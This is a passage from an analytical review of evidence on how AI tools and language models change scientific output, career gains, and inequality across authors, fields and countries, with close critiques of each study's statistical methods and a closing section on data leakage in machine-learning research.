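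Faster writing alone is unlikely to explain gains this large. By the speed-up formula, an 89% gain would require writing to have taken at least 47% of the time spent on each project, even if the model cut writing time to zero. That is conceivable for someone with many finished results to write up, but not for most laboratory biologists. Models may also have helped with code and reading, or the method may exaggerate the gain.

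Kusumegi and colleagues warn that they "do not provide causal identification". Authors choose when to start using a model, and someone with several projects to finish has a reason to try one and more papers to post. The choice of comparison group may also bias the comparison. The supplement defines this group as authors with no model-assisted preprint by June 2024, which would include people who stopped posting altogether. Their falling output would make the adopters look more productive.

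The size of the gain also depends on the statistical model. A simpler regression estimated 0.83 extra papers a year on arXiv (35% of the average author's 2022 output), 0.66 on bioRxiv (40%) and 0.55 on SSRN (30%). The SSRN gain is only half as large as in the table. Kusumegi and colleagues trust this model less because paper counts do not fit its assumptions.

The measured gain also shrinks with a stricter detector. When an abstract had to be more than half model-written to count, the gain on bioRxiv fell from 53% to 16%. The researchers explain that a strict threshold puts light users into the comparison group, which hides part of the effect. When they instead dropped authors whose classification was doubtful, the gain rose to 64%. This supports their explanation but does not solve the problem that busy authors have more chances to be flagged.

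The differences between groups are somewhat more convincing than the gains, because a bias that affected everyone equally would not produce them. The study used software that is about 85% accurate to infer authors' backgrounds from their names, and many people with Asian names grew up speaking English. On bioRxiv, however, among authors with Asian names, those at Asian institutions gained significantly more than those at institutions in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. This fits the language explanation, though the difference was not significant in the other two repositories.

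All the authors in this analysis had posted at least four preprints between 2018 and 2021, so the results describe established users of preprint servers and cannot show whether models helped newcomers to publish at all. Among these authors, those with fewer earlier preprints gained slightly more (on arXiv, for example, 44% compared with 34%).

Models may also help people find literature that a well-connected colleague would have mentioned. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened 26% more books, as well as newer and less-cited work, relative to those who came through Google. The reference lists of researchers who adopted language models changed in similar ways, with 12% more books and slightly less-cited sources. If this continues, some of the benefit will go to little-known authors who get cited, whether or not they use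 a model.

### Who takes it up in biomedicine

The biomedical study by Liu and colleagues, which is mainly about adoption, estimated the share of model-written sentences in the introductions and discussions of just over two million papers from 2021 to 2024. The share rose from 3.8% to 19.3% in countries where few people speak English and from 5.7% to 17.1% in English-speaking countries. After adjustment for journal, subfield and other differences, the rise was about two percentage points larger in the first group. Individual countries differed more, with a rise of 10.2 points in China and 3.5 in the Netherlands, where most people speak good English.

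Adoption also grew faster among less established corresponding authors, who usually lead a project: those with fewer papers, fewer citations or shorter careers. The increase was also larger in papers from universities outside the top 100. Yu found the reverse for AlphaFold, which the most productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt. Two plausible reasons for the difference are that using a chatbot takes no specialist knowledge and that scientists with a good editor or a fluent co-author need a chatbot less.

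In non-English-speaking countries, career stage made little difference to the use of language models among first authors, who usually write the draft. A senior scientist in China may find writing in English nearly as laborious as a junior one does. But authors with the advantage of having already published AI research increased their use more than others, especially in these countries.

Liu and colleagues found only a modest link between adoption and output. Authors whose share of model-written text rose by ten percentage points published about a quarter to a third of a paper more over two years. This estimate may be too high, because the study measured each author's use by the paper with the highest share of model-written text in each period, and authors with more papers tend to have a higher maximum by chance.

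### Social scientists up to 2025

Filimonovic and colleagues cover more recent years and count peer-reviewed articles instead of preprints. They matched 53,709 economists, psychologists and other social scientists who showed signs of using a model with the same number who did not. Before ChatGPT, the two groups published almost the same number of papers each year in similar journals, and had similar career lengths and mixes of fields. The users then published 19% more than their matches in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025.

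The average researcher in the sample published 0.64 articles in 2022, so a 72% gain is a little under half an article a year. Other ways of defining users and choosing matches gave gains of 52–88% for 2025. The lowest came from classifying authors only by papers they wrote alone, so that a co-author's use of a marker word such as "delve" didn't count. In every version, though, people who publish more have more chances to use a marker word, and so are more likely to be counted as users.

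In countries whose languages are very different from English, such as China, Japan and Turkey, the gain in 2025 was 97%, compared with 57% in English-speaking countries. It was 82% for researchers in the first seven years of their careers and 64% for the rest. Both differences were statistically significant. Early-career researchers may also learn new tools faster, so their larger gain isn't necessarily due to weaker writing.

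Researchers who published in coding-heavy fields gained 97%, compared with 62% for those in fields that depend more on writing. This fits the language explanation less well. The coding group included only about 2,100 researchers, but the pattern suggests that scientists who write with a model also use it for code and analysis.

Mean journal rank rose by about 1%, so the extra papers did not go to worse journals on average. Each author's best journal of the year improved by 5%, while the worst fell by 3%. Publishing more papers explains part of this spread, since it tends to raise an author's best rank and lower the worst. With the number of papers held constant, most of the decline at the bottom disappeared, but a gain of about 3% at the top remained.

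*Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) compares changes in authors' output with changes in the complexity of their language, which avoids the problem of detecting chatbot-written text. It found that the gap in rank between Chinese and native English-speaking authors narrowed as complexity rose. But language may become more complex for reasons other than chatbot use.

### The contrary result from American computer science

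Kwon and Yang (2025), in *Large Language Models in Academia*, studied 4,582 computer scientists at 194 top American universities from 2019 to 2024. Publication rates rose by about 8% after language models arrived, and younger researchers gained more than older ones, as in the other studies. But unlike in those studies, native English speakers pulled further ahead of their non-native colleagues.

The sample may explain much of this. A non-native speaker with a post at a leading American university has probably worked in English for years and may have native speakers among her students and co-authors. The computer scientists in the study also published at least eight papers a year each, on average, so few of them can have found English a serious obstacle. If a model helps non-native speakers mostly by removing that obstacle, those in this sample would gain little from it. The native speakers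 could then gain more for some other reason, such as being quicker to spot and fix clumsy sentences in the model's drafts.

The studies also seem to make different comparisons. Kusumegi and colleagues compared users with non-users, while Kwon and Yang compared all native speakers with all non-native speakers. Suppose 60% of native speakers use a model and gain 25% each, while 30% of non-native speakers use one and gain 40% each. Native speakers' average output rises by 15% and non-native speakers' by 12%, even though non-native users gain more. Kwon and Yang's results don't show that adoption differed this much, but any difference in adoption would affect their comparison.

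The boom in AI research also complicates the comparison. When Kusumegi and colleagues put AI papers back into their arXiv sample, the estimated gain rose from 36% to 48%. If native and non-native English speakers in computer science differ in how much they work on AI, some of the gap between them may come from the boom rather than from their use of chatbots.

The evidence that language models help non-native English speakers more than native speakers is therefore strongest for people who work outside English-speaking countries, and weak for those who have already made a career in one of those countries. None of these studies can rule out that productive people were more likely to adopt the models.

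### A randomised test of feedback

Wang and colleagues avoided that problem by randomly assigning 34,340 preprints to a treatment group, whose authors would get feedback, or a control group. The preprints covered 150 fields and were posted on arXiv between January and June 2024. The team dropped 3,320 papers that had already been revised by the time the feedback was ready, leaving 31,020 split almost equally between the two groups.

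Authors in the treatment group got an email with a private link to a language model's comments on their paper, which included a review, suggestions for other titles and a grammar check. Authors in the control group got no email. The emails went out in June and August 2024, one to five months after the authors posted their papers. The researchers then counted new versions on arXiv for a month.

The treatment group posted 0.044 revisions per paper and the control group 0.039. That is a relative increase of 12.55%, but it amounts to only one extra revision for every 200 papers, or fewer than 80 across the whole treatment group.

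The comparison is by assignment, so it includes everyone who ignored the email. If a quarter of the teams read the comments, and the email had no effect on the rest, the effect among readers was about one extra revision for every 50 papers. Claude Opus 5.5 can read a paper for $0.50, so an extra revision would cost about $100 for reading 200 papers, plus the price of the comments. Today's models would probably also write better comments.

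The email had a statistically significant effect only among groups with fewer advantages:

| Papers or authors | Increase in revisions | Result for the opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| No author in an English-dominant country | 19.9% | Not significant (*P* = 0.98) |
| Fewer references in the paper | 26.4% | Not significant (*P* = 0.63) |
| Lower h-index (a measure of papers and citations) | 20.2% | Not significant (*P* = 0.31) |
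| Shorter careers | 18.9% | Not significant (*P* = 0.28) |

Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that AI feedback can act as an equaliser, but a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the groups differ. Suppose the effect is 0.007 revisions per paper for junior authors and 0.003 for senior ones, each with a standard error of 0.003. The first is significant (*P* = 0.02) and the second is not (*P* = 0.32). The difference between them is 0.004, with a standard error of 0.0042 because it combines the uncertainty of both estimates. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size (*P* of about 0.35).

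The main text reports no direct test of these differences. The evidence for a difference is strongest for language, where the effect in the English-dominant group seems close to zero. Even there, assuming the same standard errors, *P* for the difference would be about 0.10. The four rows are also not independent, since junior authors usually have a low h-index. Countries counted as English-dominant if English was one of their official languages, which would presumably put India and Nigeria in the supposedly advantaged group.

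Revising a paper also does not always improve it. The experiment did not measure whether experts preferred the new versions or whether journals accepted more of them. An exploratory comparison found little difference between the groups in surface edits, and slightly more changes about ethics and novelty in the treatment group. Those changes may have improved the papers, or they may only have added a paragraph claiming novelty because the model's feedback recommended it.

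The control group did not get an email without comments, so some authors may have revised because the email reminded them of a paper they had meant to fix. Wang and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, partly because the emails also affected later behaviour. Among authors who had hardly used models before, the estimated model-written share of later abstracts was 15.0% in the treatment group and 14.2% in the control group. The difference suggests that some people read the comments and liked them, but the email may also have advertised AI tools.

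A major strength of the design is that everyone in the treatment group got the same kind of feedback, regardless of how well they wrote prompts. A university or preprint server could offer the same service to all its authors. When scientists have to seek feedback themselves, those who know what to ask may gain more.

### When good prose stops being a signal

Journals have limited space, so if some authors write better English, others may lose out. Science|Business reports on another University of Basel study, which found that papers from non-English-speaking countries have moved slightly closer to an American standard of writing. Christian Rutzer, who worked on this study and the one of social scientists, expects stronger competition for English-speaking researchers whose papers used to succeed more for their language than their content. That competition would be fairer, provided editors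 can still recognise good content.

Editors and reviewers have long used writing as a rough guide to quality. It takes effort to explain a result clearly, and people who take care over their sentences may also take care over their data. A model removes most of the effort. To see whether the guide still worked, Kusumegi and colleagues scored each abstract with an inverted version of a standard readability formula:

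complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.8

Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published in a journal or conference if the abstracts showed no signs of a language model, but less likely if they were model-assisted. The same reversal appeared in 28,000 referee reports on 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference. It also appeared when the researchers counted promotional words instead of syllables.

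The reversal appears in the data but is small. On arXiv, a rise of 20 points, which takes about a quarter of a syllable more per word, was associated with 8% higher odds of publication for papers without signs of language-model use and 16% lower odds for model-assisted ones. After the researchers controlled for field and month of posting, the odds were only about 4% higher and 4% lower. At ICLR, the same rise was associated with ratings 0.1 points higher for the first group and 0.06 points lower for the second, on a scale from 1 to 10.

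Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex model-written language often hides weak research. Mathijs de Vaan, one of the team, says in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that this creates a serious problem for people who evaluate science. But the detector mostly catches authors who leave the model's wording in place, and they may be careless in other ways. It would count careful authors who rewrote the model's sentences as unassisted. Reviewers may also dislike prose that sounds like a chatbot, which would make good papers less likely to be accepted too.

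If prose becomes less informative, editors will need another way to judge papers, especially if easier writing leads to more mass-produced ones. The obvious substitute is the author's reputation. Suppose 60% of papers from well-known universities are good, compared with 40% from little-known ones, and that 80% of good papers but only 40% of weak ones used to have polished prose. The table gives the probability that a paper is good, which an editor who knew these figures could calculate with Bayes' rule. The last column shows the case where a language model polishes every paper.

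| University | Author's own prose | Before models | After models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known | Polished | 75% | 60% |
| Well-known | Rough | 33% | 60% |
| Little-known | Polished | 57% | 40% |
| Little-known | Rough | 18% | 40% |

Language models help a good scientist with poor English at a little-known university, because editors no longer mark her down for her prose. But a good writer at the same university loses her one way to stand out. She used to rank above a careless author from a famous university and now ranks below him, because their prose is now similar and only the university's name separates their papers. An editor could avoid this by reading the methods closely, but editors have little time for that when submissions are rising.

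Kusumegi and colleagues predict that editors and reviewers will rely more on authors' pedigree, which would work against the gains from easier writing. They did not measure whether this has happened. A direct test would check whether, among papers of similar quality, an author's university has influenced acceptance more since 2022.

The study of social scientists provides some indirect evidence, up to 2025, against the idea that editors have begun to rely heavily on reputation. Users in countries whose languages are far from English published in journals ranked about 2% higher on average than before, relative to their matches, while users in native English-speaking countries saw no significant change. If editors had begun to rely heavily on reputation, authors in the first group might have ended up in lower-ranked journals. But country is a poor proxy for reputation, since the group also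 includes professors at prestigious institutions such as Tsinghua University in Beijing.

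## How adoption and its rewards differ between fields, institutions and countries

Scientists need only a draft and a chatbot to improve the English in a paper, but to benefit from a model that finds patterns or makes predictions, they need suitable data, training in how to use the model or colleagues who already know how, instruments to test its predictions, and readers who notice the results. Fields, universities and countries differ in all of these, so two scientists with the same model can benefit from it to very different degrees.

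### Data that suit the method

In principle, AI could help almost every scientific field. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (Gao and Wang, 2023) uses 74.6 million papers published between 1960 and 2019 to estimate how much each field could gain. Gao and Wang listed what AI can do by extracting verb-noun pairs, such as "learn representation" and "detect object", from the titles of AI papers and patents. They listed what researchers in each field do by extracting similar pairs from the titles of the field's papers, then measured how far the two lists overlapped.

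The overlap was similar across disciplines, which suggests that nearly all of them could benefit from AI. Their use of it, measured by how often papers mentioned its methods, varied much more. Differences within disciplines were also large. According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Is Revolutionizing Science. Are Scientists Ready?* (2024), AI was four times as likely to affect tasks in the study of biological systems, the field of the AlphaFold 2 paper, as tasks in horticulture or food science. But an overlap in titles doesn't show that a field has enough data to use AI. The phrase "improve prediction" could appear in titles from a field with millions of measurements or one with a few dozen.

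*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) gives more recent figures on actual use. The researchers used a language model to identify, from the abstracts of about 227 million academic works, those that used AI to collect or analyse data. In 2024, 10% of neuroscience papers that reported a method used AI, compared with fewer than 1% of those in ecology. As a check, the researchers compared abstracts with full texts for about 348,000 *PLOS ONE* articles.

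| Domain | AI use in 2024, all abstracts | *PLOS ONE*, abstracts | *PLOS ONE*, full texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | 5.0% | 17.0% |
| Life sciences | 4.4% | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | 2.4% | 11.2% |

Counting AI use from abstracts misses most of it and can exaggerate the differences between fields. In *PLOS ONE*, physical scientists used AI 3.1 times as often as life scientists according to the abstracts, but 2.4 times as often according to the full texts. Neither count would include an ecologist who had a chatbot write the code for an ordinary regression.

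The supply of data seems to explain much of where scientists use AI. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, studied 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise AI research, and it identified 310,957 of the papers, or 0.75%. Subjects with plenty of data had far more AI research than others. The amount of AI research in a subject had almost no relation to how topical the subject was, how much attention its papers had attracted or whether funders favoured it.

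Hao and colleagues argue that this narrows science. To measure the range of a set of papers, they turned each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers with similar content lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and calculated

knowledge extent = largest distance between any paper in the batch and the centre of the batch

The typical extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others, and it was smaller in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers concentrate on a few popular results without building on each other's work.

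The 4.63% is a difference between AI papers and other papers, although the abstract describes it as a shrinking of the topics that scientists study. AI papers could cluster without any other topic losing researchers, especially as they make up less than 1% of the total. Some of the clustering may also come from shared vocabulary, since a program that compares texts will rate two papers as more similar if both describe a neural network. Castro-Torres and colleagues found clustering with a simpler measure. In most fields, the five most popular topics' share of AI papers was about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. AI research therefore seems to concentrate on fewer subjects, but it is much less certain that science as a whole has narrowed.

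Papers that use AI could each contain something new even if they all rely on the same dataset. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI scored higher on novelty and citations, though the result depended on how researchers used AI.

Most of this evidence is about older methods that needed a lot of data. A researcher who studies a rare disease could do little with them, even if the software was free. Models such as TabPFN, which can work with a few hundred rows, may weaken the link between data availability and adoption, but Hao and colleagues have only preliminary results for the period since general-purpose models became common.

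### Colleagues and training

Scientists often learn a new method from someone who already knows it. Among AI papers outside computer science, Gao and Wang found that specialists in the field wrote about 40% without a computer scientist and about a third with one. The joint papers were increasing faster, and disciplines that used more AI had a larger share of them (a correlation of 0.84). Castro-Torres and colleagues found that almost 75% of papers using AI cited at least one computer science paper, compared with under 30% of other papers. These findings do not show that computer scientists caused the adoption, because a biologist who already wants to train a neural network has a good reason to look for a computer scientist.

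Gao and Wang also searched 4.2 million university course syllabi for references to AI papers. Outside computer science, mathematics and engineering, they found no statistically significant link between how much AI a discipline taught and how much it used (a correlation of 0.49) or could use (0.26). They conclude that training lags behind demand. However, judging by their *P*-values, the calculation included only about 14 disciplines, so the true correlation between teaching and use could be anywhere from about zero to 0.8. Even a weak correlation would show only that the disciplines that use AI most are not reliably the ones that teach it most, not how much teaching any of them needs.

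These data end in 2019. Agents can now do some of the work that biologists used to need help with, so lacking a collaborator may matter less. Biologists still need enough training to notice when an agent has tested the wrong thing.

Several organisations in Africa offer such training. BioStruct-Africa, the charity that Nji co-founded, held a workshop in Douala, Cameroon, in October 2024 on using AlphaFold to predict protein structures and search for possible drugs. According to *Supporting structural biologists in Africa requires resources and capacity building*, five people applied for every place. *BioStruct-Africa's scalable framework for AlphaFold-enabled research training and sustainable workforce development* (Amofa, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader programme that combines AlphaFold with experimental work and drug design, because many scientists also lack equipment and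 lasting mentorship. The numbers of applicants and participants show strong demand, but they do not measure what people did with the training afterwards.

In September 2026, the Sainsbury Laboratory, a British research institute, and its partner GetGenome taught 61 researchers from 18 organisations in Tunis and Sfax, Tunisia, to use AlphaFold. Over two days, the participants predicted protein structures, judged how far to trust them, compared them with related ones and tried designing proteins. The laboratory's *Closing the gap* (2026) reports that their average self-rated confidence in running a complete AlphaFold workflow rose from 0.8 to 4.2 out of 5. All 32 people who answered the question said they would recommend the workshop, and 91% of respondents said they were very likely to use what they had learned.

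A survey before and after a workshop is weak evidence that it worked. People who have never run AlphaFold will probably feel more confident after doing it once with a trainer in the room, even if they could not repeat it alone. The results came out on 1 October, too early to show whether anybody used the training in research. Everyone who answered the question about recommending the workshop said yes, but nearly half of the participants did not answer it. If all of them would have said no, the share in favour would be 52%. Participants may also have given kinder answers because the trainers had just spent two days helping them.

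With five applicants for every place, organisers could run a much better test by choosing among the suitable applicants by lot, then following both those who got a place and those who did not. Suppose that 40% of the first group publish something using AlphaFold within two years, compared with 20% of the second. With 100 people in each group, that difference would be about three times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With 20 in each group, it would be only 1.4 times, and the organisers could not be confident that the training had helped. The Tunisian workshop trained nine local facilitators to teach it again, so a larger trial might not cost much more.

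### Testing predictions, and the study that MIT disavowed

Scientists also need a way to find out which predictions are right. Suppose a model proposes 100 new compounds, of which ten work. A laboratory that can afford to test all 100 will find all ten. One that can afford only 20 tests and chooses compounds at random will find two on average. If it has an expert choose the 20, and 30% of her choices are right, it will find six. The same model is worth much more to a laboratory with money or good judgement.

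For about six months, the MIT paper whose findings UNCTAD repeated seemed to show how much judgement mattered in practice. Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, claimed that a large American company had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for discovering materials, with research teams randomly assigned to three waves that began in May 2022. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that output rose by 81% among the top tenth of scientists but hardly at all among the bottom third. It attributed this gap to the best scientists' ability to tell which of the model's suggestions were promising, while others wasted their tests on false leads.

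Economists had good reason to like this result, which seemed to come from a randomised trial in a real laboratory and explained why AI might widen gaps. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal*, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited the paper.

Acemoglu and Autor, whom the author had thanked in a footnote, came to doubt the research and took their concerns to MIT, which reviewed them in early 2025. In May the university publicly disavowed the paper and asked that it be withdrawn from arXiv. It did not publish its findings because of student privacy law, so outsiders do not know exactly what was wrong.

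Some evidence still supports the general idea, including Yu's study of who adopted AlphaFold, but it is less direct. A 2023 study by Tranchero, which Toner-Rodgers cited, found that drug companies with more knowledge of a subject gained more from large genetic datasets. That study does not depend on the disavowed data, but it concerns companies using genetic data, not scientists using AI. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in a working paper also titled *AI in Science*, describe a theoretical model in which better AI raises output more if a larger share of scientists are AI experts. The model explains how a complementing effect could arise, but it does not measure one.

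In experiments on writing and coding, by contrast, less-skilled people gained most. Expertise may well matter more for deciding which compound to test than for writing a paragraph. But without the MIT paper, there is no good estimate of how much more the best scientists gain.

### What AI users gain in their careers

Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first research project, compared with 8.70 years for the others.

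Much of this could be selection, since prolific authors again have more chances to be counted as users. Suppose AI has no effect on anyone's output, 0.75% of all papers use AI, and a scientist counts as an AI user once her name is on one of those papers. Suppose also that half of all scientists write five papers in their careers and the other half write 50. Someone with five papers then has a 4% chance of becoming an AI user, and someone with 50 has a 31% chance. The AI users would average 45 papers and everybody else 24.

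Hao and colleagues checked for some kinds of selection. The differences remained when they looked only at researchers who published continuously, and when they compared scientists whose careers had started in similar ways. This makes it more likely that AI contributed to the differences, but scientists with similar early records can still have very different grants, supervisors and ambitions. The team acknowledges that it "cannot fully identify the causal linkage" between AI and scientific impact.

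The results on promotion have other weaknesses. Of the junior scientists who used AI, 45% went on to lead a project, 13.64% more than in the comparison group, but the paper gives only *P* < 0.2 for this difference, and only for four of the six disciplines. Team size could also explain part of the difference, because AI papers had an average of 5.57 authors and other papers had 6.90. If every project has one leader, 18% of the authors on an AI paper would lead it, compared with 14% on other papers, even if using AI had no effect on their ability.

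AI teams were smaller mostly because they had fewer junior scientists, an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 on other teams. Working on an AI team may help a young scientist's career, but there may be fewer places for young scientists. A comparison of those who got places cannot show what happened to those who didn't.

### Whose AI papers get cited

Readers also affect what a scientist gains. Tan, Chen and Bu (2026), in *Translating AI into scientific impact*, studied 12.8 million papers outside computer science from 360 institutions, published between 2000 and 2024. They counted how many of each paper's references were to AI research and how many citations the paper received within five years. Leaving out some details, their model was

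expected citations = exp(*a* × (any AI references) + *b* × (share of AI references) + controls)

"Any AI references" is 1 if the paper cites any AI research and 0 otherwise. The controls include field, year, team size and the first author's citation record. Across the whole sample, *a* was 0.032 and *b* was 0.571. A paper with 10% AI references therefore received about 9% more citations than a similar paper with none.

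Tan and colleagues report that senior first authors gain more from citing any AI research, while junior ones gain more from citing a lot of it, and that institutions in the middle of the AI rankings gain more than those at the top. The claims about junior authors and institutions are based only on *b*, but a paper that cites AI research gets the effects of both *a* and *b*, so the table adds them together.

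| First author or institution | Extra citations with 10% AI references | With 30% AI references |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 years since first paper | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| 6–17 years | 5.4% | 16.0% |
| 18–50 years | 6.1% | 16.2% |
| Weakest quarter in AI | 5.1% | 15.2% |
| Second-weakest quarter | 9.2% | 24.7% |
| Second-strongest quarter | 9.7% | 21.8% |
| Strongest quarter | 10.2% | 21.8% |

By these estimates, senior authors stay ahead until about 44% of a paper's references are to AI research, a share that few papers are likely to reach. Institutions in the second-weakest quarter overtake those in the strongest at a share of about 15%, but the differences among the upper three quarters are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The clearest pattern, that the weakest quarter gains least, fits a modest complementing effect. Even these institutions regularly appear in rankings of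 AI research, so the study provides no evidence about the ecologist's small college.

The citation response also depends on the field. Papers that cited any AI research received more citations in engineering, philosophy and sociology, but fewer in several other fields. In economics and materials science, papers with a larger share of AI references received fewer citations. A materials scientist and a sociologist could therefore use the same method equally well but be cited at different rates.

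Tan and colleagues suggest that institutions in the middle do well because their papers attract readers from a wider range of fields. When they took the range of citing fields into account, the difference in *b* between the second-weakest and strongest quarters shrank by about 24%. But this range partly depends on the number of citations, which it is supposed to explain, because a paper with only one citation cannot have citations from several fields. The whole study also treats references as a sign that a paper draws on AI, although an author can cite a paper on neural networks without using them.

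Castro-Torres and colleagues, who classified papers by method, found that in every field except education, more than half of AI papers were cited at least once within three years. In most fields, AI papers did better than papers without AI. The researchers call this advantage "unwarranted" in their abstract, but they did not measure whether the papers deserved their citations.

Journals also retracted AI papers more often in many fields. In dentistry, an estimated 0.92 per 1,000 AI papers were retracted, compared with 0.44 per 1,000 other papers. The largest difference was in education, at 12.3 per 1,000. In the physical sciences and engineering, AI papers had the highest rate in only four of 17 fields. Extra scrutiny of well-known papers does not fully explain the pattern, since it also appears among papers with at least one citation. The comparison accounts for the year, language and type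 of publication, but not for the publisher. If one publisher withdrew a large batch of fake AI papers, it could produce a big difference in a field where retractions are rare.

### Women and minority scientists

There is less evidence on gender and race. Gao and Wang used an American survey of scientists and engineers with doctorates to estimate the share of women and under-represented minorities in each discipline. Disciplines with a larger share of women had lower scores for both actual use of AI (a correlation of −0.56) and potential use (−0.59). The correlations were stronger for under-represented minorities, at −0.73 and −0.71. Sociology, where women hold about half of the doctorates, scored about half as high as physics for actual use.

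These correlations compare about 15 disciplines, not individual scientists. For example, sociology has a higher share of women than physics and uses less AI, but female sociologists may use as much AI as their male colleagues. Gao and Wang's analysis of individual careers is therefore more useful. After researchers began working on AI, a larger share of their papers tended to become highly cited, but the increase was smaller for women and minority scientists. This gap could be due to biased readers or to differences in funding, subjects or co-authors. The data end in 2019, so they do not show whether chatbots have changed anything.

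### Adoption between countries

Rich countries publish the most AI papers per person. Castro-Torres and colleagues found high rates in North America, Australia and much of Europe, as well as in some newer research systems such as those of China, Saudi Arabia and Iran. Rates were lowest in sub-Saharan Africa. As a share of everything a country publishes, however, AI papers were most common in a belt of countries from Indonesia to Algeria, particularly in and around India.

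Poorer countries' apparent lead over richer ones may partly reflect when their papers were published. The shares cover all papers from 2002 to 2024, and AI only became common after about 2015. Suppose that 1% of papers in every country used AI before 2015 and 5% did afterwards. A country that published half of its papers after 2015 would have an overall share of 3%, while one that published 80% of them after 2015 would have 4.2%. A country with a fast-growing research system would therefore have a higher share even if its scientists used AI no more than anyone else. Countries that specialise in engineering would also have higher shares.

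Some of the difference may still be real. A computer scientist in India can train a small model on a public dataset without a laboratory, but following up an AlphaFold prediction usually requires one. India's share of AlphaFold-related papers was less than half the American share.

Inequality in the number of AI papers has risen. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, collected more than five million AI publications from 2000 to 2024, and over 200,000 papers whose authors thanked a supercomputing centre or mentioned using a supercomputer. They measured inequality between countries with the mean log deviation:

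MLD = average of ln(mean output of all countries / output of one country)

The mean log deviation (MLD) measures how unevenly papers are distributed among countries. It is zero if two countries each publish 50 papers, and about 0.51 if one publishes 90 and the other 10. Over the past decade, the MLD rose sharply for AI and supercomputing papers but stayed about the same or fell slightly for research as a whole.

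A country can have a high share of AI papers in its output and still fall further behind countries that publish more in the number of AI papers. For example, a country that publishes 10,000 papers a year would add 800 AI papers by raising its AI share from 2% to 10%, while one that publishes 500,000 would add 20,000 by going from 2% to 6%. China and the United States led the growth that Bianchini and colleagues recorded.

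Supercomputers are even more concentrated. Bianchini and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power in April 2025 and China about 15%. They also found that papers combining AI with a supercomputer were unusually original. After they accounted for the authors' institutions and earlier citations, the predicted chance that a paper introduced a term that others went on to use was about 5% with neither, 7–8% with one and 16% with both. If the two effects added up, the figure for both would be about 10%. Bianchini and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the strongest research groups find it easiest to get time on a supercomputer.

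A shortage of supercomputers cannot explain most of the gap in AI papers, because only about 1% of AI papers in 2024 acknowledged using one. The true share is probably higher, since the search found only 62–70% of supercomputer users in two checks and excluded cloud computing. Even so, most AI research seems to run on ordinary machines.

Bianchini and colleagues also found that countries with more supercomputing power produced more breakthrough papers. But they compared national totals, and a large country usually has more of both because it has more scientists. Dividing both figures by the number of scientists would better show whether extra computing power helps.

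## How easy analysis produces unreliable research

The usual measures of what scientists gain from AI are counts of papers and citations, which include wrong results along with right ones. A scientist without statistical training used to need a statistician, who might tell her that her data could not answer her question. She can now get the analysis from an AI agent without hearing that objection.

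Slow analysis also limited the number of false discoveries. If each analysis takes the ecologist a month, she can test three ideas over a summer, but if each takes ten minutes, she can easily test 100. At the usual threshold for statistical significance (*P* < 0.05), about five of them will look like discoveries even if all 100 are false.

Before ChatGPT existed, Princeton machine learning researcher Sayash Kapoor complained that people promote machine learning as something researchers can learn in a few hours and use by themselves. In the 2022 news story, which Machine Learning Times republished, he also said that nobody would expect a chemist to learn to run a laboratory from an online course, and that peer reviewers don't have time to examine the models closely.

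### Data leakage and its forms

Researchers test a model on data it has not seen to estimate how well it will predict new cases. Data leakage makes this test unreliable. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a false relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. The relationship does not hold for new cases, so the model usually scores better in the test than it will in use. The paper distinguishes eight forms of leakage, all of which could occur in the ecologist's study.

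| Form of leakage | How it could happen with the meadows |
|---|---|
| No separate test data | She scores the model on the same 500 plots that trained it |
| Preparing all the data together | She fills in missing moisture values with an average that includes the hidden plots |
| Choosing columns on all the data | She picks the measurements that best predict species in all 500 plots, then hides 100 plots |
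| Duplicates | An assistant entered some plots twice, and the model trains on one copy and predicts the other |
| Illegitimate columns | She predicts the number of species from the number of flowering species |
| Training on the future | She trains on this year's survey and "predicts" last year's |
| Related rows | She hides some plots but trains on their neighbours in the same meadow |
| Unrepresentative test data | She tests on meadows near a road and makes a claim about all meadows |

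Some of these errors are hard to spot without knowing the subject. One study that Kapoor and Narayanan cite predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Another, on autism, left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

The effect on the score also varies. Filling gaps with an average over all 500 plots instead of 400 of them barely changes the score, because the two averages are nearly the same. But choosing columns using all the data can produce an excellent score even when the data contain no real pattern.

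### A 3% error rate from random numbers

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman demonstrate this in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* with a simulated study of 50 patients, half of whom have a disease, and 5,000 measurements of each patient. The measurements are randomly generated and unrelated to the disease, so any classifier will be wrong about 50% of the time on new patients.

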